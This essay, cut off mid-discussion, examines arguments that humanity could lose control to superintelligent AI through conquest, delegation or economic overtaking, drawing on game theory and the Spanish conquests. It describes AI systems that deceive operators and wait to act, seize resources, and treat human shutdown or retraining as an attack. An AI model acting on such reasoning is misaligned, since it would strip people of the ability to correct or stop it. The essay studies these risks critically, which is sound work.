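# Losing Control of Society to Smarter Machines: What the History of Transfers of Power Suggests

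## The claim and how it can be tested

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Researchers call a machine of that kind, or a population of such machines, a superintelligence. Some of them worry that people who lived alongside one would stop running their own affairs. Machines would direct businesses, ministries, courts and armies, and nobody would be able to correct or dismiss them. In support they often cite history, and in particular the fate of peoples who came under the power of better-equipped outsiders. Their case consists of two claims:

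1. The loss-of-control claim: people could lose control of economies and states to machines far more capable than themselves.
2. The historical claim: less capable groups have usually fared badly under the power of more capable ones, so people would probably fare badly too.

The loss-of-control claim is a forecast about technology and institutions, and no past event can settle it. The historical claim is partly a generalisation about past events, so anyone can check that part by collecting cases and looking at how the weaker party fared. A person can also accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who expects machines to take charge may think they would govern well, and someone who knows how badly conquered peoples suffered may think machines will remain tools.

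Checking the historical record is harder than it sounds because the cases people remember differ from the full set of cases that occurred. History books devote much space to massacres and fallen empires but seldom cover a small people that lived quietly under a stronger neighbour. The record can also leave out bad outcomes, since some groups vanished without leaving anyone to write about them.

### From Butler to the gorilla problem

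The worry that machines will take control of society is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler treated machines as a new kind of life that was evolving faster than animals, and asked what creature would succeed humanity in "the supremacy of the earth". He answered, in the text at Darwin Online, that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become the inferior race but, as IFLScience notes, thought the machines would have no need to suppress or destroy them. Machines would keep us much as we keep horses and dogs, and we might well live better than before. Butler nevertheless ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, so he evidently did not think a comfortable life was enough to make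 machine rule acceptable.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that machines able to think would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, the novel into which Butler had worked his letter.

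The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, proposed a mechanism in 1965. Because designing machines is mental work, a machine that surpassed people at all mental work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

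The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its best-known modern form in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), under the name of the "gorilla problem". Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide, although a gorilla is much stronger than a human.
2. Humans hold this position because they are more intelligent.
3. People may build machines that exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
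4. The future of humanity would then depend on what the machines do, unless people find some way to prevent it.

The comparison shows clearly that a species can lose its say over its own future without anybody intending it, since early humans had no plan to subordinate gorillas. But "intelligence" in step 2 has to mean more than individual cleverness, because a lone person in a forest does not rule over gorillas. Human dominance rests on language, accumulated tools and cooperation among millions, so the matching worry concerns large numbers of machines working together as much as one brilliant machine. Gorillas also had no part in designing humans and could not test them first, as people can with AI. Step 4 concludes only that people would be dependent. Whether that would harm them depends on how the more capable party behaves, and in some cases the dependent party does well, as in the AI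 researcher Geoffrey Hinton's example of a baby who gets its way with its mother.

No one has published evidence of a machine that fits step 3, but progress towards one is fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the doubling time solid but the horizons uncertain by a factor of about two. Models do less well where the work calls for judgment. When METR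 asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also do less well on everyday research than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work. Yet METR estimates that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI, as Lifland,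 Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### Capability, power and control

The gorilla problem moves quickly from intelligence to supremacy, passing over at least three distinct things: capability, power and control. Capability is how well a person, group or machine performs a wide range of tasks, including planning, invention and persuasion. Power is the means to achieve many different aims, and includes money, force, legal authority and the cooperation of others. Control is the ability to direct a system, correct it and take back authority given to it. A general may be a better strategist than anyone in parliament and command every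 tank in the country, but parliament still controls the army as long as the general would obey an order to resign.

*AI takeover and human disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), examines the step from machine power to human loss most closely. It begins with two meanings of "power". "Power-to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and "power-over" is the ability to get someone else to do what they would not otherwise have done. Power-over need not wrong anyone. A good basketball coach, for example, directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate. People could also be disempowered through incapacitation, which is the loss of the means to build a good life, such as food, shelter and social ties, or through disenfranchisement, which is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

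Bales uses these terms to argue that machines can gain power without people losing it. Domination always comes at someone's expense, since nobody can dominate without somebody being dominated, but one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer grows rich and so becomes able to do more, and so do the patients. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gather power concerns power-to: money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal, so a system that selects its actions to promote a goal has a reason to acquire them. Concluding from this that people must lose power would mean treating power-to as if it were domination.

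The better arguments are that an AI system might acquire power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, because a system that is too weak cannot overpower people, and one that is too strong may have nothing to gain from their work and nothing to fear from them. Even within that zone, force has to work better than trade. War uses up resources and its outcome is uncertain, and people under attack could use AI systems of their own, so a system might do better to pay for human labour than to compel it.

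The other argument does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. A system might take resources that people need, regardless of whether they work or resist. Whether it has a reason to do so depends almost entirely on how much its goal requires. A system built to advise on one stock trade in the next minute needs very little, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, can always use more, so it would have a reason to seize nearly everything if it could.

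Bales concludes that the matter is unsettled. He finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, pursue goals without limit and have no regard for human welfare, but he considers the existing arguments for those premises speculative. Anyone who uses history as evidence therefore needs cases that show the conditions under which a stronger party chose to trade with a weaker one, rule it, push it aside or leave it alone, and not only a count of defeats and massacres.

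Control raises a separate difficulty, because it can weaken even when the people in charge do nothing differently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt them. If AI capability grows faster than the capacity for control, the gap widens. No one has an agreed scale for either quantity, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can calculate a danger level from it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap need not mean that control has failed, since the existing safeguards may have had a margin to spare.

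### Conquest, delegation and economic overtaking

Control over a state or an economy has historically passed from one group to another in three main ways. One is conquest, in which outsiders take control by force or the threat of force. Bales analyses an AI takeover of this kind, in which systems actively seize power.

Rulers can lose power through delegation, when a servant they hand work to becomes the master. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Their aims may differ, and the agent usually knows more about the work. A king who leaves the treasury and the army to a chief minister hears about both mainly from the minister. The more capable the agent, the more there is to gain from delegating and the harder it is to check the results. Most delegation is still harmless. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, people who hand over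 decisions may keep the right to overrule them, the option of replacing whoever makes them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. People lose control when these safeguards stop working.

In economic overtaking, a new group becomes more productive and gains wealth and influence until the old group's consent no longer matters much. This can happen without a battle or a disloyal servant. The old group loses its leverage, the bargaining strength it has because others need its work, taxes, soldiers or agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. The loss of leverage is also a danger at the upper end of Bales's Goldilocks zone. A machine that has no use for human labour has no reason to force people to work, but, as Bales notes, it also has one less reason to avoid harming them.

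Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. A group is relatively disempowered when its share of the economy shrinks, even if it grows richer. For example, if its income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold, its members can buy twice as much as before, but their share falls to a fiftieth of what it was. Disempowerment becomes absolute when the group can no longer secure its basic needs or its safety, for instance because richer buyers have bid up the price of land and energy beyond its reach. Relative loss does not have to end in absolute loss, but as a group's share shrinks, it has fewer means to prevent it.

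To cede something is to give it up, so "ceding power" describes delegation best. It fits economic overtaking more loosely, because each decision to buy from a machine or hire one is voluntary but nobody decides on the total. It fits conquest poorly, since defeated states have often "ceded" territory in treaties they signed under threat of further war, which is hardly a free choice. One route can also lead to another, as when a minister given command of the army turns it on the king. One premise on Bales's list is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. If that is right, even a violent takeover by machines would probably begin with delegation. Cases of rulers displaced by their own servants may therefore be better guides than the more famous conquests.

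### Four outcomes

"Fared badly" can mean several things, and a writer who picks a different meaning for each case can make the historical record support almost any conclusion. A fair test requires asking the same four questions about every case.

- Survival: how many members of the group died as a result, and did it continue to exist as a people?
- Living standards: what happened to food, health, income and length of life?
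- Legal standing and self-rule: could members own property, go to court and choose who governed them?
- Influence over the future: did the group's choices still affect what the society became?

The last three questions correspond roughly to Bales's incapacitation, domination and disenfranchisement. Bales sets extinction aside as a separate subject, but a historical test must include it, because some transfers of control killed most of the people who went through them. Deaths and diet are easier to measure, using censuses and skeletons, than influence over the future, which is largely a matter of interpretation. Each question also needs a point of comparison, because a people that was poorer fifty years after losing control might have grown poorer anyway, and descendants may gain from a change that ruined their grandparents.

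Hong Kong in the last decades of British rule shows how far the answers can diverge. By the 1990s its people were among the longest-lived in the world, and their average income had caught up with Britain's. They also had dependable courts. But they never elected their governor, and they had no seat of their own at the negotiations when Britain and China settled the territory's future in 1984. Hong Kong did very well on survival and living standards, had mixed results on legal standing and self-rule, and did badly on influence over the future. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, humanity as a whole could likewise be permanently disempowered while living in material prosperity.

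## Why people could lose control: the argument from theory

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its own civilisation through economic overtaking and routine delegation, even if no AI system ever sought power. They call a system "aligned" to the extent that it does what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. Their argument has six steps:

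1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As machines replace people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results can drift away from what people want.
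4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

### Votes, purchases and the need for human work

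People exercise explicit control when they vote out governments, boycott companies or go on strike. Implicit control is harder to notice, Kulveit and colleagues write, "because we have never seen its absence". In the United States consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages and somebody pays the customer to work, even if none of these people care about each other.

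States similarly depend on people. They need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much public schooling and the spread of the vote to this dependence, and point to governments that live on oil revenue as a sign of what happens when the dependence weakens. Culture has also had a safeguard, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

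Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states that relied entirely on human labour have still seized property and committed genocide. They claim only that this dependence limited how badly states could treat people, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

The stable share of income going to labour is also a problem for step 3, since it stayed stable through electrification and the spread of computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas a machine that can do nearly all mental work leaves them very little. Healthy wages at first would not prove them wrong, because in a simple model they include, wages rise while automation is partial, as the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete.

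### How competition and feedback could drive the loss

People would still have to hand over the work. A company whose managers review every decision is slower than a rival that lets software decide, and if the software decides well, the slower company loses customers. A skilled worker takes years to train, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computers that run it. Employers also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, but few equivalent costs for machines. The expectation of automation can also speed it up, because young people avoid training for work they expect to disappear, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to automate.

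Governments face military and economic rivals. Unlike companies, they are also tempted to replace officials, who build power bases, and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with obedient machines. A ruler who did this would gain efficiency and remove one of the oldest checks on rulers.

This pressure depends on how well the machines work. Where they make expensive mistakes, firms that keep their people outcompete those that replace them. A government can also hold every firm in a country to the same rule, so that obeying it puts none at a disadvantage, but no comparable authority exists over governments.

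Losses in one part of society can then cause losses in another. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and profit more. Tobacco companies used their profits this way for decades. Remedies can also move the problem from one part of society to another. If wages disappeared and the state supported everyone from a tax on machines, citizens would depend on the state for income while the state no longer needed their taxes, so they would have less leverage over it.

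Culture can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, and not only because people like it. A small early example, which did little harm, is Sydney, a volatile, hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting.

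Feedback can work in people's favour too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the paper, asks why three systems that start out serving people would not keep each other doing so, since people with money would pay for culture that is good for them and support governments that protect their money. One of the paper's authors replied that the feedback could just as easily work against people. That is true, but then step 5 explains how a loss of control would grow, not why it would begin. It would most likely begin in the economy, so a great deal depends on whether people keep an income.

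Gradual disempowerment can happen without a plot by AI systems or a single decisive moment. Each system may do exactly what its owner asks, and each owner may have a sensible reason for asking, so making every system obedient would not be enough to prevent it. In a sudden takeover, by contrast, systems with aims of their own deceive their operators, wait until they are strong enough and then act together. The defence against a takeover is to detect such aims and keep the ability to switch the systems off.

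### Trade with a more capable partner

The main economic reason to expect people to be safe is comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage at a task if it gives up less by doing it than others would, even if others do it better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the job herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

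The same reasoning applies to machines that outperform people at everything. Suppose computer chips are scarce, and in an hour one chip can produce either 100 designs or, by steering a robot, 10 repairs. A person can produce either 1 design or 2 repairs in an hour. The machine's side gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. If they trade 4 designs for each repair, the machine's side saves 6 designs per repair, and the person gets 8 designs for an hour's work instead of 1.

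But a person also has to eat and live somewhere. In an eight-hour day the person makes 16 repairs, which can sell for at most 160 designs because machines could do each repair at a cost of 10 designs. Now suppose land and energy become scarce, and the amount that keeps one person alive for a day could instead run a chip for an hour. That hour is worth 100 designs, so the person can outbid the machines and have some designs left over.

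Then better software makes each chip ten times as productive at both tasks. The machines still give up 10 designs for each repair, so the person's comparative advantage has not changed, and a day's work still earns at most 160 designs. But the land and energy that the person needs could now produce 1,000 designs. No wage that a buyer would willingly pay covers the cost of staying alive, and the person ends up in roughly the same position as working horses after engines replaced them. The textbook argument leaves this out because it assumes that the workers exist and covers only how to divide the tasks.

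Salib and Goldstein accept the point. They write that if energy limits an AI system, its incentive would be to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that the scarce input will be something people do not need, such as specialised chips, and suggest that a very capable system might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But chips run on electricity, so a system that could make them in abundance might soon be short of energy again. Comparative advantage implies that some trade will benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side will earn enough from it to live on.

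People could also live on what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if machines earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines did earn wages, cheap copying would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The essay concedes that wealth would become highly concentrated, though still in human hands, because only a small fraction of people own much capital.

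Jan Kulveit replied in the discussion below the essay that property depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that people may struggle to own the right assets while technology transforms the economy, as the landed aristocracy did during industrialisation. Another co-author of the paper added that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and their safety would depend on their property rights still being respected when they had nothing else to offer.

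### Promises that nobody can enforce

The other main reason for optimism is law and mutual benefit. If conflict harms both sides, a capable machine and a weaker humanity should be able to agree on terms that suit them both. Political scientists have studied why such agreements fail between states. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things, so some peaceful division should nearly always leave both sides better off. Suppose two states dispute $100, a war would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning everything. Each can expect $30 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

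Rational leaders may still fail to reach such a deal because each has reasons to bluff about their side's strength. They may also fail because one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal later. This commitment problem arises even if the two sides know everything about each other.

Suppose people and machines have $100 to divide in each of two years, and the winner of a war in the first year would take all $200. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war in the first year but only a 10% chance in the second, and fighting costs each side $20. A war in the first year is therefore worth 0.8 × $200 − $20 = $140 to people and 0.2 × $200 − $20 = $20 to the machines. Both would do better under a deal that gave people $75 a year, which would be worth $150 to people and $50 to the machines. But in the second year the machines could keep the whole $100, and people would have to accept it because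 they could expect to lose $10 by fighting. People therefore attack in the first year, because the most they can count on from peace is that year's $100, which is less than the $140 they expect from war.

Fearon's general model runs over many periods, and the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning a war now and in the next period. The declining side's cost of fighting is c, measured against a stake of 1 per period, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides give the next period relative to this one. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack. He sees this fear in Germany's worry about Russia's growing army before 1914, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

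The formula also shows that a slow shift is dangerous in a different way. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the declining side would lose one full year's stake by going to war. If the rising side's chance of winning is 20% today and will be 30% next year, the declining side fights. If that chance rises by only three percentage points a year, the declining side always does better by giving way, and its share shrinks each year along with its own chance of winning. Gradual disempowerment could follow this pattern, with resistance never looking worthwhile.

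Concessions can shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) showed that wars over such concessions and wars against a rising rival share the same basic mechanism. Giving machines control of a power grid or an army would be a concession of this kind, because it would change who could enforce the next agreement.

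Salib and Goldstein propose a way to avoid conflict between people and AI systems. In their model, each side chooses between attacking and holding back, and a human "attack" includes shutting a system down or retraining it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had held back. A treaty against fighting would not help, because no court would remain to punish the winner after a successful attack.

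Courts can, however, enforce small bargains. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, much as companies can, but not rights to privacy or to copy or improve themselves freely. A system might trade a vaccine formula for computing time, and later make another such trade. If each trade gains each side 3, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 that an attack would bring, so both have a reason to keep the peace.

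The proposal is ingenious, but the arithmetic depends on generous assumptions. Discounting, the lower value that people place on later gains, limits the total value of trade however many exchanges there are. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and say that including it would only require more exchanges. But if each side discounts by more than 0.06% per exchange, even endless trade is worth less than 5,000. Rapid trading could keep the discount per exchange below that level. A harder problem is that the model treats conquest as a single prize, when the winner could go on producing with the land and power stations it had taken. If those yielded more than 3 per round, trade would never be worth as much as conquest. People would be safe only while they were worth more as trading partners than the resources they occupied, which comparative advantage failed to ensure in the example of the repairs.

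Even with favourable numbers, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, since a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think that legal rights would help by signalling peaceful intentions. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have long traded with each other, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, those groups had broadly similar abilities, and AI is a concern here because its abilities might not be similar to people's.

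Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to systems of moderate power, roughly those in Bales's Goldilocks zone. Rights might help such a system grow too strong to need bargains, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as disclosure to regulators and a ban on buying weapons or political influence. Kulveit and colleagues instead list restrictions on AI ownership of assets among the possible safeguards. The two proposals respond to different dangers, because property gives a machine something to lose in a war but also helps machines overtake people economically sooner.

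### Correcting a slow loss

The strongest practical objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that slow problems allow time for correction. A takeover might be over before anyone could respond, but people could study a gradual loss of control as it happened and use capable AI to help fix it. If everyone's survival were at stake, everyone would have a reason to act. The essay suggests leaving most of the work until the problem appears.

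Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to weaken people's ability to correct it. Strikes lose their force when machines can do the work, as do protests when machines staff the police. The early stage might also look like prosperity, with rising output and falling crime, so the clearest warning could come after people had lost much of their leverage. One co-author pointed to the race between AI developers, whose participants already impose harms on everyone but continue anyway. The slowness of the process therefore helps only if people act on early, ambiguous signs.

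The essay also gives a reason to doubt that everyone would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were truthful and obedient, those people would learn of the danger and could agree to stop it. Kulveit replied that people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve them more than they control them. Another author noted that leaders may be unable to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, or may accept a century of wealth in return for losing control afterwards. The essay's guess is that all people losing control to reliably aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But if only a few dozen people kept control, most people would still lose the ability to govern themselves.

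The essay argues that partial alignment might not last either. Mostly trustworthy systems could help researchers remove the remaining faults, and systems that sabotaged the research would belong to the takeover scenario. One reply was that a fix might go unused because safer systems could be less competitive. The essay's own attempt at the opposing case similarly imagines about twenty AI companies in rival blocs, customers who prefer flattering software to truthful software, and governments that cannot verify one another's systems. The author found this case more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

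Finally, the essay questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI that governed better might increase their effective control over what happens to them. Refusing its help could be a serious mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. But people who accept this help stay in control only if they can still correct and dismiss the AI.

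Kulveit replied by asking whom the machines would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, human officials would end up approving whatever the systems produced. If they served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship. He compared the first case to the British monarchy, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power so quietly, since one was executed and another deposed after defying Parliament.

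## Conquest by small forces: case histories and death tolls

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests of the early sixteenth century in which a few hundred or a thousand Europeans took control of places with far more people and wealth. They succeeded even though their technology was only somewhat better, they knew little about the regions they invaded, and they fought among themselves. People who doubt that machines could seize control by force often assume that an attacker must be stronger than everyone else put together, and Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, offers these conquests as counterexamples.

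### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million subjects, and more than 200,000 people lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way to the capital, Cortés fought some local peoples and recruited others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and governed through him.

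Cortés had no authority to make conquests, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own soon landed to arrest him. He defeated it in a surprise attack and enlisted the survivors. Meanwhile the people of the capital turned on the Spaniards, who fought their way out one night in the summer of 1520 with heavy losses. Moctezuma died during the revolt, and accounts disagree about which side killed him. In May 1521 Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors defended the city, which fell that August.

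Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war and agreed to meet Pizarro, who claimed to come in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants and issued orders through him for months before killing him. Pizarro then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca generals. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. Resistance lasted until 1572.

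From 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a Portuguese plan to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains these victories. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and sailed away, they would not have taken over Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had done this before. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The rulers they attacked had no such experience. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest lead in technology and strategy can be enough for conquest. By analogy,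 an AI system would not need miraculous weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion. It might not even fight people directly, because those who followed its advice could defeat those who did not, and the AI could end up in charge.

### Who did the fighting

Historians have for decades rejected the idea that a few Spaniards defeated an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall shows that native and black fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. A 2021 Oxford University Press publication likewise credits tens of thousands of Mesoamerican guides, warriors and translators. Only about one in 80 to 200 attackers at the final siege of Tenochtitlan was Spanish, by Kokotajlo's own figures.

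Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent histories and calls it misleading even to ask how so few Spaniards beat such large armies. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians reviewed, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamericans. The story of a few Spaniards defeating large armies came largely from the conquistadors, who wanted rewards from the king. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, their reports of service deliberately understated the native forces. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, painted their own version, in which they rescued him during the siege.

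*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a 2004 review of Restall's book in Times Higher Education, complained that earlier scholars had already debunked most of the myths and that Restall sometimes attacked straw men.

Kokotajlo acknowledges the allies and counts recruiting them as part of the Spaniards' skill. But much of that skill came from native people. The Totonacs, a people of the Gulf coast, told Cortés about the Tlaxcalans and supplied scouts. In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo says native people were coaching Cortés "all the time". The Tlaxcalans fought him for about 20 days before deciding that he could be useful against the Aztecs.

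Kokotajlo asks why the Spaniards, and not one of their allies, ended up in power. He admits that diplomatic cunning is only part of the answer. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since each ally had a homeland to protect and old enemies next door, while more Spaniards kept arriving from overseas.

### Disease, failed expeditions and the size of the lead

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. That epidemic alone killed 30 to 50% of Mexico's native people, according to estimates collected in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019). It also killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power. In the late 1520s an epidemic killed a similar share of people in the Inca territory. By most accounts the dead included the emperor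 and his chosen heir, whose deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

Kokotajlo at first qualified his claim, adding that small forces can win like this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat. The historical record gives him some support. Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage and won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox arrived, and Afonso had no epidemic to help him. The Black Death killed 30 to 50% of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, yet no band of adventurers took over a kingdom. But the plague struck European kingdoms and their rivals alike. In Mexico, most Spaniards had survived smallpox as children, so the epidemic killed Aztec commanders but not Spanish ones.

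The caveat covers political division as well as disease. Cortés found subjects ready to revolt, Pizarro found a civil war, and neither could have raised a large army without these divisions. Kokotajlo would have done better to keep the caveat, since it weakens his argument only slightly: divided societies are common.

He also understates the conquistadors' failures, saying there were not many to set against their successes. In 1517 Maya warriors at Champotón killed about half of an expedition of roughly a hundred men. Pánfilo de Narváez took some 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and four survived. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado marched on the northern Inca lands in 1534, lost many of his native recruits in the Andean snow, and found that a rival Spaniard had got there first. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade outside Portuguese control, and Chinese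 fleets beat Portuguese squadrons in 1521 and 1522. These defeats make the average small expedition look much less formidable. But the Aztecs had to win every time, while Spain could withstand repeated defeats because adventurers mostly raised their own money and more were always willing to try.

The lead in weapons may have been larger than "modest". Eurasian armies had developed steel blades, armour and cavalry over many centuries, and no army in the Americas had faced any of them. Restall accepts that weapons mattered, but in a passage quoted by SuperSummary he warns that explaining everything by them is a modern version of the old belief in European superiority. He prefers to explain the conquest by a combination of five factors, beginning with epidemic disease and including divisions among native peoples.

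The conquests therefore support a narrower conclusion than Kokotajlo's. A small group can gain control of a large society if many people in that society have reasons to help and its rulers fail to unite against the newcomers. The cases do not show that a modest lead would have been enough without that help.

### What the Tlaxcalans gained

If a stronger newcomer needs allies, joining it early might be the safest choice. The Tlaxcalans are the best test of that idea. Their independent state lay inside Aztec territory, and an Aztec embargo cut it off from trade. Their bargaining position was strongest in the summer of 1520, when the remains of Cortés's army retreated to Tlaxcala. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* recounts that Cuitláhuac offered to end the embargo if they changed sides. Their leaders debated the offer and stayed with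 Cortés. If they had accepted, his expedition would probably have ended there.

The Tlaxcalans maintained that Cortés had promised to free them from tribute and give them several towns. Spain delivered only part of this, and it broke its treaties by taking control of the whole region, including its allies. But according to *Tlaxcala (Nahua state)*, the city largely escaped the pillage that followed the conquest. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by a non-historian, lists other benefits: some relief from tribute, somewhat better jobs, the right to bear arms and permission to keep their own names.

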